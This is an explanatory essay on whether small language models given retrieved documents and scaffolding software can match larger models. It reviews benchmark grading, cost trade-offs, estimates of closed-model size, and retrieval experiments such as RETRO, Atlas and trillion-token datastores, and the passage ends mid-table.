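# Small models with retrieved context against larger models, and what benchmark gains show about intelligence

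## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, on 100 hard programming problems. The model ran inside software that made it plan, keep notes and try again, and it solved 92.4% of the problems. Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model from Anthropic, solved 90.4% with a single call per problem.

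Results like this are used to support a wider claim about language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The claim is that the documents and software around a model matter more than its size. Supporters argue for spending on those documents and software instead of on larger models, and sometimes doubt that size has much to do with intelligence. Critics answer that a small model with this help has simply had more information, computation or preparation for the test. Some of the disagreement is real, and some arises because people use the same words to make different claims.

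### Parameters, context, retrieval and scaffolds

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from the text so far with a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts a huge body of text well, and they store whatever the model keeps from that text, such as grammar, facts and programming habits. "Small" and "large" refer to how many parameters a model has. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tested models whose parameters are public, including some with 8 billion parameters and some with about a trillion.

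Even a published parameter count can mislead, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Gao and colleagues also tested, has 552 billion parameters and uses 16 billion for each token. It has about twenty times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but uses fewer for each token.

Context is the text a model receives when it answers: the instructions, the question, any pasted documents, and the results of earlier steps. Reading it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In retrieval, a program automatically searches a collection of documents, the datastore, for relevant passages and adds them to the context. Without retrieval, a model answers closed-book, from its parameters alone. The software developer Willison (2026) gives an example in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*. With search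 switched off, he asked Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, to list his open-source projects. Opus 4.8 began with four well-known ones and a warning that its knowledge was patchy, while Fable 5 produced a long list with dates. A much smaller model with a search tool could probably have found the list on his website.

A scaffold is the software around a model. The explainer *What is scaffolding* defines it as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine, which is broad enough to cover a ten-line script. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "harness" and divides its work into six jobs. The harness turns the outside world into text the model can read, assembles the context, decides when to call the model again or stop, carries out the model's proposed actions, stores notes and files, and checks results. Retrieval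 is often one component of a scaffold. Most scaffolds call the model many times per task, which raises test-time compute, the computation used to produce an answer rather than to train the model.

### How answers become a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The problems in the opening case come from LiveCodeBench. It runs each submitted program on hidden tests (inputs and expected outputs that the model has not seen) and counts the problem as solved if the program passes. The score is the share of problems solved, which Gao and colleagues averaged over five runs.

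Grading rules can decide which model leads when scores are close. Gao and colleagues found two defects in the standard grader. It compared each output with a single stored answer, although four of the 100 problems accept more than one. It also fed some programs the first line of their input repeatedly, so correct programs failed. Before the repairs, Fable 5 scored 87.4% and the scaffolded Qwen model scored 84.4%; afterwards, they scored 90.4% and 92.4%. The repairs look justified, since correct programs should pass, but grading details can easily erase a two-point lead.

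Another choice is which answer to mark when a system produces several. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) uses the example of a hypothetical system whose attempts are each correct with probability 0.2. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But the user receives only one answer. If the system picks a correct answer 65% of the time when there is one to pick, the user gets a correct answer about 58% of the time. Published studies report both types of figure.

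### Three claims in the same words

"Context and scaffolding matter more than size" can mean any of the following:

- **The head-to-head claim:** a given small system beats a given large one on a given test.
- **The spending claim:** a unit of effort (money, computation or labour) spent on context or scaffolding buys more than the same effort spent on parameters.
- **The intelligence claim:** parameter count matters little to intelligence.

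The head-to-head claim is the easiest to check, but it still needs careful wording. In the opening case, "matches" is safer than "beats" because Gao and colleagues' statistical test found no significant difference between the two scores (p = 0.88), and their data are consistent with the Qwen system being 0.8 points worse.

A head-to-head win does not establish the spending claim, because a win compares two finished systems and leaves open what each cost to build and run. Emadi has an example, with invented numbers, in which two systems are equally good. One relies on a larger model and costs 5,000 units to develop and 0.04 per query. The other relies on retrieval and costs 1,600 units to develop, index included, and 0.09 per query. Their total costs meet where

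(5,000 − 1,600) / (0.09 − 0.04) = 68,000 queries.

Below that volume retrieval is the better buy, and above it the larger model is. The test scores are identical in both cases.

The comparison also depends on how improvement is measured. In another of Emadi's invented cases, two models each choose between two answers, and retrieval raises the probability of the right answer from 0.35 to 0.45 for the small model and from 0.49 to 0.55 for the large one. The small model gains more, but its probability stays below 0.5, so it still picks the wrong answer, while the large model now picks the right one. Someone counting only correct answers would conclude that retrieval helped only the large model.

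Some evidence points towards the spending claim. Guo and colleagues note that going from the 70-billion to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, raised training from 7 million to about 31 million GPU hours and added 2.6 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On a benchmark of real software bugs, reported scores for the same model, GPT-4o, range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. These figures suggest that scaffolds are a better use of money, but they come from different tests, and MMLU scores are already close to the maximum. They also leave out the engineering hours behind the better scaffold.

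Even if the spending claim is true, the intelligence claim does not follow from it. The spending claim is about where the next unit of effort should go, while the intelligence claim is about how much size contributes in total. Suppose a system's performance is the product of two quantities, 10 for the model and 2 for its context. Adding one unit to the context raises performance from 20 to 30, while adding one to the model raises it only to 22, so the next unit should go to context. But if the model's quantity were zero, performance would be zero no matter how much context was added.

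Measurements suggest that size still matters. Guo and colleagues report web-browsing results for the Qwen3.5 family under a common scaffold. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 41.5%, and scores fell with each step down to 9, 4 and 2 billion. The evidence is clearer for stored facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on increasingly obscure questions. Benjamin and Lawrence reran his analysis and rejected much of it, but they confirmed under every variation they tried that recall of rare facts did not improve among open models of equal size between 2023 and April 2026. Over the same period, models of equal size got much better at tests of general problem-solving and programming. Parameter count therefore seems to limit some abilities more than others, which makes it hard to give a single verdict on size. The claim about intelligence also assumes that benchmark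 scores measure intelligence, which needs a separate argument.

### The unmatched comparison

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B alone (66.8%), Qwen3.8-27B in the scaffold (92.4%) and Fable 5 alone (90.4%). They did not run Fable 5 in the scaffold because of its cost, and they acknowledge that its gain is unknown. Comparing Qwen3.8-27B in the scaffold with Fable 5 alone is an unmatched comparison, because the small model has help that the large model lacks.

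The missing number is the one that a claim about size most needs. Whether the scaffold does more for the small model than for the large one depends on

(92.4 − 66.8) − (Fable 5 in the scaffold − 90.4),

and the second bracket is blank. Guessing at it from other models does not get far. With an earlier version of the scaffold, Claude Opus 5 rose from 88% to 95%, while Kimi K3, with about 2.8 trillion parameters, stayed at 86%.

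Unmatched comparisons are still useful. Emadi separates controlled comparisons, which change one component and hold the rest fixed, from deployment comparisons, which identify the available system that best meets a need. A buyer choosing between the two systems as they stand would want to know that the Qwen system completed a run of 100 problems for about $48, compared with $61 for Fable 5. But a deployment comparison cannot show how much of a difference is due to size.

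Two systems can also be matched on scaffold, documents or budget, and a pair matched on one may differ greatly on another. The scaffolded Qwen model generated roughly fifteen times as many tokens as Fable 5 did on the same problems. Its win is therefore a win for a small system by parameter count, but perhaps not by the amount of computation used to answer.

### When the larger model's size is a guess

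The phrase "a much larger model" often relies on an inference about size. Gao and colleagues list Fable 5's size as undisclosed. Anthropic launched it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, which is a claim about performance. Willison noted on the day of release that the company had said nothing about size. He offered a reasonable guess that the model was large, based on its slowness, its price and the extent of its knowledge.

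Developers often don't disclose the size of their models. According to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company withheld. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size.

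Outsiders have tried to estimate model sizes, sometimes from speed and price. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* uses this method to estimate that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as the older GPT-4, though it says the figure could be off by a factor of two. If that is even roughly right, a newer leading model is not always a larger one, so "frontier" cannot be used to mean "large".

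The other way to estimate a model's size is to measure how much text it remembers. Nikolić tested how well models predict the next word in 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, reasoning that nearly every model has trained on them and that larger models remember more of them. He calibrated the method on 19 open models and derived lower bounds for 21 closed ones, including 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. The bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models whose size he could check, but they can be very loose; for example, one model with a trillion parameters got a bound of 111 billion.

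Point estimates are even less reliable. Li extrapolated from his obscure-fact questions to about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Benjamin and Lawrence found that his code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They treat the gap mainly as a sign of how fragile the method is, and do not present the lower figure as the true size. A comparison that calls a closed model "fifty times larger" depends on an estimate of this quality.

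### Who makes the claim and who resists it

Scaffold builders mostly make the spending claim. Gao and colleagues conclude that in many cases orchestration, their word for splitting a task over many calls, is "a cost-effective substitute for model scale". Developers of retrieval systems similarly argue that a model can look up knowledge in a datastore instead of storing it all in its parameters. Advocates of small models welcome the conclusion because these models are cheap to run and work on users' own machines. Willison has said that he does not care how much a model knows if it handles text and code well and can search for the rest, though he concedes that deeper knowledge of software libraries might make a model a better programmer. *What is scaffolding* describes a few people who go further and pursue scaffolds as an alternative to scaling on the way to artificial general intelligence.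 They include the company Conjecture, which also considers the approach safer.

Advocates of scale reply by citing scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as parameters, training data and computation grow. They argue that a scaffold can only draw on abilities the model gained in training. Benchmark designers have a more practical worry that help can turn into cheating. For example, the rules of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, penalise runs that fetch the solutions from the internet.

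Researchers who study measurement object more to the conclusions people draw from the results than to the results themselves. Guo and colleagues argue in their survey for taking scaffolds seriously, but they also write that the Terminal-Bench evidence "does not support a harness-only interpretation", because stronger models score higher inside the same scaffold. Emadi declines to infer general intelligence from benchmark gains at all. He would accept a result as a reason to spend differently only if the study graded the answer the user receives, gave the system only information it would have in use, and counted the costs the buyer will pay.

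## How retrieved text can replace knowledge stored in parameters

Each fact a model stores takes up some of its parameters, so a model that can look facts up in documents should need fewer parameters.

### What a fact costs

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of N equally likely values takes log₂ N bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the example of a university's founding year, which takes about 9 bits to specify if it is known only to lie between 1500 and 2025. A model cannot work out the year by reasoning, so a model without retrieved text has to store it.

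In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made up data whose information they could count exactly in bits. They invented up to 20 million people and drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random from fixed lists. There were 67,200 possible birth dates (16 bits) and 300 possible universities (8.2 bits). Each person's facts total about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They then trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people and used each model's accuracy in reproducing the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

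When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the facts about one invented person takes about 24 parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. In a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3, although the model used less than 9% of its parameters at a time. The total parameter count therefore seems to matter more for storing facts than the number in use.

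On these figures, even a small model has room for most of what people look up, but the figures come from nearly ideal training. When each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity halved to 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed in seven parts of junk text for every part of useful text, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. Labelling the useful text with its source raised that to half. Ordinary web text is full of junk and rarely repeats an obscure fact a thousand times, so real models probably store far less than the ideal figure.

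Other estimates vary widely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter on random labels, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1. In all of these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to parameter count, but the number of bits per parameter depends heavily on what the model memorizes and how it is trained.

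That makes it risky to convert a parameter count into a number of facts. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues trained their models for only 50 to 200 passes through the data, and recall kept improving up to 1,000 passes, so longer training would probably lower the estimate.

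### Why rarely mentioned facts come last

Some facts appear on the web far more often than others. To measure how this affects a model's accuracy, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

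Models seem to do worse on questions about obscure things because they were trained on fewer relevant documents, not because the questions are harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest questions. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after removing the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents and barely changed on those that had lost few.

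Size and frequency can partly stand in for each other. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored how far each reference was real. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the following curve explained 60% of the variation:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. In the steep middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24 within three of the four model families, while ten times as many published works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores facts in overlapping patterns that interfere with one another, that frequent mention strengthens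 a fact's pattern, and that more parameters reduce the interference. Their data fit this explanation but do not rule out others.

It is less clear how much size helps with the rarest facts. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works of very different popularity, which they measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. They concluded that scaling mostly helps with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models improved on questions about rare facts, but so slowly that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match a person who has the text. Their introduction gives the figure as a quadrillion, or 10¹⁵, which suggests that the exact number is unreliable.

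Both results come from 2022 models, and the extrapolation now looks too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text before it in the original article. By that standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them. Rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones but were much harder to recall. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

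Wikipedia is a favourable test of stored knowledge, since developers are likely to give it priority in training, whereas private documents or last week's news would not be in the parameters. Still, the finding suggests that a retrieved passage may often help a very large model recall a fact already stored in its parameters, and some extra computation may do the same. For a small model, the passage mostly supplies a missing fact.

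### From question to answer

Most retrieval systems follow the same sequence. The figures below come from *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system built largely at Meta.

1. The software splits the documents into passages. Atlas's copy of Wikipedia became 37 million passages of under 200 words each, with an average of 78.
2. A small neural network, the retriever, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages about similar things get similar lists. This happens once, in advance, and the stored lists form an index.
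3. When a question arrives, the retriever embeds it too and compares it with the passages. Atlas multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so a higher total means a closer match.
4. The system ranks the passages and keeps the best few. Many systems re-score the leading candidates with a slower, more careful method. In training, Atlas re-scored its top 100 with the latest version of the retriever and kept 20.
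5. The system inserts those passages into the model's context next to the question.
6. The model, often called the reader at this stage, writes an answer from the question, the passages and whatever its parameters contain.

BM25, an older method, matches words instead of comparing embeddings, and gives rare words more weight. It needs no training, and Mallen and colleagues found that it worked better than an embedding-based retriever for the least popular subjects.

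Every step of retrieval can fail. Splitting a document into passages can separate a name from the sentence about it, or the right passage can rank just below the cutoff for what the model receives. In Mallen and colleagues' main test, which gave the model only one passage, that passage contained the answer 42% of the time.

Knowledge moved out of the parameters still takes up memory. Atlas's full index of Wikipedia and web pages took 587 GB of fast memory, while an 11-billion-parameter reader takes about 22 GB at two bytes per parameter. Izacard and colleagues compressed the index to about 50 GB without serious loss, but a system with few parameters may still need a lot of hardware.

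### kNN-LM, RETRO and Atlas

Three systems from 2019 to 2022 provided most of the evidence that retrieval can make up for a smaller model or less training. They differ in where the retrieved text enters the model.

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, left the model untouched and changed only its output. Their system, kNN-LM, first runs the model over a collection of text. At every position it stores an embedding of the preceding words together with the word that came next. When the model later has to predict a word, the system finds the 1,024 stored positions whose preceding text is most similar and looks at which words followed, giving closer matches more weight. This produces a second set of probabilities, which the system mixes with the model's own:

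p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next word, and λ is the weight on the stored text. A weight of 0.25 worked best on the main test. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.1 and the stored text gives it 0.6, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225, more than twice the model's 0.1.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit of retrieval in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error in which lower is better. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 19.59, and the same design trained on all 3 billion tokens scored 15.17. When they gave the first model a datastore of the 3 billion tokens, it scored 13.73, so looking the text up worked better than training on it. Both models had the same number of parameters, so the experiment shows that a datastore can replace additional training data but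 doesn't directly test whether it can replace additional parameters.

Some of the benefit may not come from added facts. kNN-LM improves predictions even when the datastore holds only text the model has already trained on. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) traces 55% of that improvement to combining two of the model's internal representations, which needs no retrieval.

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a model that brings retrieved text into the network itself. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it retrieves similar chunks from a datastore, along with the 64 tokens that followed each one. BERT, an older language model, embeds the chunks and stays fixed, so the index doesn't go out of date during training.

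The main model uses the fetched text through cross-attention. At certain layers, for each position in the text it is processing, the model weights every fetched token by relevance and adds the weighted average to that position's internal state. Text fetched for one chunk can influence only the predictions after that chunk. RETRO can therefore fetch new material as it generates text, instead of searching only once at the start as a simpler system does.

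With a datastore of 1.75 trillion tokens, a RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters predicted text about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which have roughly 25 times as many. Borgeaud and colleagues also compared RETRO with their own models without retrieval, which is more informative. Adding retrieval helped about as much as multiplying the parameters by ten, and the gain did not shrink as models grew from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. If that pattern continued, a large model would benefit from the same datastore as much as a small one. Part of the gain came from overlap between the datastore and the test text.

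On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, RETRO answered 45.5% of the questions correctly after further training, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval. On a collection of mathematics problems, it predicted the text no better than the model without retrieval. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that the retrieved passages didn't help there.

Izacard and colleagues trained Atlas's retriever and reader together. For a training question q with a known answer a, the reader computes p(a | d, q), the probability of that answer given the question and a retrieved passage d. Training then adjusts the retriever to weight passages in proportion to this probability. The retriever therefore learns which passages are useful to this particular reader, without needing passages labeled as relevant.

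Atlas, which has 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4% on Natural Questions with 64 training examples, while PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 39.6%. This comparison became a standard argument for retrieval, but the two models were tested under different conditions. PaLM had no retrieved documents and received the examples only in its prompt, while Atlas's developers used them to adjust its parameters.

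The result also depended on the kind of question. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Atlas scored 47.9% after training on five examples per subject. That beat GPT-3's 43.9% but fell far short of the 67.5% that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored without documents. Izacard and colleagues read the passages Atlas had retrieved for 50 exam questions it answered correctly. In 26% of cases a passage plainly contained everything needed to answer the question, and in 28% the passages offered no obvious help.

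A more direct test of what the documents contribute used questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club a footballer plays for. After training with 2017 answers and a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, Atlas gave the correct 2020 answer 1.5% of the time. When Izacard and colleagues swapped in a 2020 copy without retraining the model, the figure rose to 53.1%, so the facts clearly came from the Wikipedia copy.

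The other experiment compared ways of training a smaller reader, again with 64 examples from Natural Questions. The reader scored 6.5% without retrieved passages. Adding a retriever without training the reader to use passages raised the score to only 9.0%. Training the reader on retrieved passages while keeping the retriever fixed raised it to 39.9%, and training both together raised it to 45.0% at best. Most of the gain therefore depended on the reader learning to use the passages. Later models trained on long and varied text usually don't need this special training, but they can still differ in how well they use passages.

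### A simple model of the score

A short formula puts these pieces together:

S = k(1 − h) + (1 − k)ru

The share of questions that a system with retrieval answers correctly is S = k(1 − h) + (1 − k)ru. Here k is the share the model would answer correctly alone, and h is the fraction of those that it gets wrong after seeing retrieved text, perhaps because a passage about a different person with the same name misleads it. For the questions the model would get wrong alone, r is the probability that the search finds a passage containing the answer, and u, or utilisation, is the probability that the model then answers correctly. The first term counts the correct answers the model keeps, and the second counts those it gains through retrieval.

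The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measured:

| System | k | h | r | u | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with search | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Large model, closed-book | 0.55 | – | – | – | 0.55 |
| Large model with the same search | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.90 | about 0.86 |

The small model with search beats the closed-book large model by more than 12 points, but loses by about 18 when the large model gets the same search. Retrieval adds about 43 points to the small model and 31 to the large one. In this example, retrieval helps the small model more, but the large model still scores higher when both use it.

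Measured values can be much less favorable. Mallen and colleagues sorted GPT-3's PopQA answers by whether the model was right alone and whether it was right with a retrieved passage. It was right both ways on 24% of questions, right only without the passage on 10%, right only with it on 17%, and wrong both ways on 49%. This gives k = 0.34, h = 0.10/0.34 ≈ 0.29, ru = 0.17/0.66 ≈ 0.26, and S = 0.41. Retrieval turned almost three in ten of GPT-3's right answers wrong, and the passage contained the correct answer in only 14% of those cases.

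Searching only for some questions can prevent some of the errors that retrieved text causes. Mallen and colleagues had GPT-3 search when a question's subject was below a certain popularity and otherwise answer from its own knowledge. Their best version answered 46.5% of questions correctly, about five points more than any method that treated every question the same way. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they could answer few questions reliably without retrieval. Searching selectively may therefore help larger models more than smaller ones.

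The formula uses the same r and u for every question, although search may work less well for obscure subjects. It also leaves out the benefit of passages that help without containing the answer. But it is good enough to predict when a small model with search should outperform a larger one.

The small model is most likely to win on questions that ask for a single, rarely mentioned fact, because the large model's closed-book score is low there and one good passage is enough to answer the question. But the search has to be good. With the other illustrative values unchanged, the small model needs r above about 0.58 to beat the closed-book large model's 0.55. At the 42% that Mallen and colleagues measured for a single passage, it would score only about 0.46.

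When both models have the same search, the large model should usually keep a lead, but the lead should shrink as the search and the reading improve. Each extra point of closed-book knowledge adds (1 − h − ru) points to the final score, which is 0.3 of a point for the small model in the table. If retrieval supplied unknown answers as reliably as it preserved known ones, this gain would be zero, and stored facts would give the large model no advantage. Any remaining lead would have to come from better reading or from ignoring bad passages more often.

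Questions that need several steps should favour the large model. Suppose the system must find and correctly use three passages to answer a question, and its success with each is independent of the others. When the small model doesn't already know the answer, its chance of getting it right falls from 0.6 to 0.6³, or about 0.22. The large model's chance falls from 0.72 to about 0.37, so its relative advantage in these cases grows from 20% to more than 70%.

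In the extreme case, such as a new mathematics problem or an unfamiliar bug, no passage contains the answer. Then r is close to zero and the score falls to k(1 − h), slightly below the model's score without retrieval. Retrieval might still help by supplying a definition or a worked example, but a small model is unlikely to catch up with a much larger one on such questions through retrieval alone.

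## Experiments that trade documents against model size

The formula above implies that a small model with search should beat a larger closed-book model on single-fact questions, but fall behind it when both use the same search. Several research groups have varied both the model and the document collection in their experiments, and the results can be used to test both predictions.

### What a larger collection buys

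Most retrieval research before 2024 used collections of a few billion tokens, such as Wikipedia, and the much larger collection used for RETRO was never fully released. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built an open datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. About 83% of it is general web text, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and code. The researchers left the language models unchanged. For each question, a retriever with 177 million parameters selected three passages of 256 words, which the researchers put in the model's prompt before five worked examples and the question.

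The gains were largest on questions about facts. Llama-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, rose from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. With fewer than 100 billion tokens of documents to search, it outscored Llama-2 13B and the newer Llama-3 8B on both tests when those models answered without retrieved documents. The gains on exams were small, from 45.8% to 49.3% on MMLU and from 36.6% to 39.4% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The smaller model did not overtake the larger one on these exams.

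These comparisons are unmatched, and the larger models also improved when they had the datastore. Llama-2 13B has less than twice as many parameters as the 7B model, and Llama-3 8B is about the same size as the 7B model but better trained, so the wins are weak evidence about much larger models.

Having the right documents can matter as much as having many of them. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 7B scored 34.6% with either the full datastore or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia was the ideal collection for that test because the people who wrote the reference answers had worked from the 2018 version. On TriviaQA, the model scored about four points higher with the full datastore than with Wikipedia. A broad collection is mainly useful when nobody knows in advance which documents the questions will need.

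Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, ran a more direct test of the trade, because every model in their main comparison had search. They split 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and tested five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with anywhere from one part to all twelve. Each model received the eight best passages and the same prompt. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, Ning and colleagues asked how many parts the smaller model needed to match the larger model with one part:

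| Smaller model → larger model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B → 1.7B | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.7B → 4B | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 4B → 8B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8B → 14B | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The study used a generous rule, under which the smaller model had to match the larger one on only one of two measures. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. In the study's best-known example, a 1.7B model with four times the documents beats a 4B model. It did so on Natural Questions, scoring 29.3% against 27.8% by exact match, but on TriviaQA it needed seven times the documents. On WebQuestions, another set of search queries, the two models tied by exact match when the smaller one had four times the documents, but the smaller model never matched the larger one by F1, even with all twelve parts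 of the document collection.

Among the mid-sized models, extra documents made up for one or two steps in model size. On Natural Questions, the 4B model with two parts scored 32.1% by exact match, just above the 14B model with one part (31.8%). The 1.7B model scored only 30.9% even with twelve parts. The gains shrank quickly as parts were added. With one part, models correctly answered 16% to 21% of the questions they had missed without retrieval. The second part added only 3 to 4 points, and parts after the sixth added little.

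The larger models could also have used more documents. When Ning and colleagues gave every model the same collection, larger models scored higher than smaller ones, except for a few close results between the 8B and 14B models on WebQuestions. Enlarging the collection from one part to twelve reduced the 14B model's lead over the 1.7B model from 8.5 to 6.8 points on Natural Questions and from 16.8 to 14.1 on TriviaQA. This fits the second prediction, that with equal search the larger model stays ahead, but by a somewhat smaller margin.

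### Whether the smallest models gain most

Published models of different sizes often differ in their training as well. To control for this, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained their own models, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They put other text from the same source into datastores of up to 20 billion tokens. On nine benchmarks they measured how much five retrieved passages lowered the perplexity of the correct answer, that is, how much more probable the passages made it. They fitted the improvement with

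gain = C · N^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore, with N and R counted in billions in the outer terms. C, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted for each benchmark. A positive δ means that smaller models gain more, and a positive ζ means that models with less training per parameter gain more. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions δ was about 0.6, so with the same datastore and the same training per parameter, the fitted gain is about 16 times as large for a 30-million-parameter model as for a 3-billion-parameter one.

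Singh and colleagues also report that the improvement per billion datastore tokens was greatest at 30 million parameters and had largely levelled off by 3 billion parameters. This measure probably exaggerates the difference between small and large models. Most of the benefit came from the first few tokens per parameter, and the largest datastore held 0.6 billion tokens for the smallest model and 20 billion for the largest, so dividing by datastore size tends to favour the small model.

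The pattern reversed when the researchers counted correct answers. On all six multiple-choice benchmarks where they could fit accuracy, both exponents were negative, so larger and better-trained models gained more. Both patterns can hold at once, as in Emadi's invented example of two models choosing between two answers. Retrieval therefore helps the smallest models most when measured by the probability they assign to the right answer, but not, on these tests, when measured by how often they choose it. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where a model has to write the answer itself, exact-match scores barely changed.

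Singh and colleagues found that, in the median case, a datastore with one token per parameter produced 91% of the largest gain they observed. This looks at odds with the trillion-token experiment, in which Shao and colleagues saw factual scores keep rising up to 1.4 trillion tokens. The two experiments may have measured different benefits. When Singh and colleagues read the retrieved passages, many were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. A small collection can supply the topic, which may be enough to make the right answer more probable, but finding a specific fact takes a far larger collection.

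Retrieval also helped when the text came from the model's own training data. For models of 728 million parameters and up, it gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. Emadi lists three possible sources of a retrieval gain: new information, easier access to information the model has already trained on, and extra computation spent on a longer input. The experiment shows that new information accounts for only a small part of the gain here, but it does not separate the other two sources. Models this small probably stored much of their training data too weakly to recall it.

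### When the passage contains the answer

A small model may also fail to use a good passage. Pandey (2026) set out to measure this separately from search quality in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* The study used 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two documents. Pandey first ran each model without documents to find which questions it could answer alone. Each model then answered again, once with passages from an ordinary search and once with a list that began with a passage guaranteed to contain the answer. The main results cover the 756 questions for which the collection held such a passage.

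| | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right without documents | 1.3% | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Wrong alone, right with guaranteed passage | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
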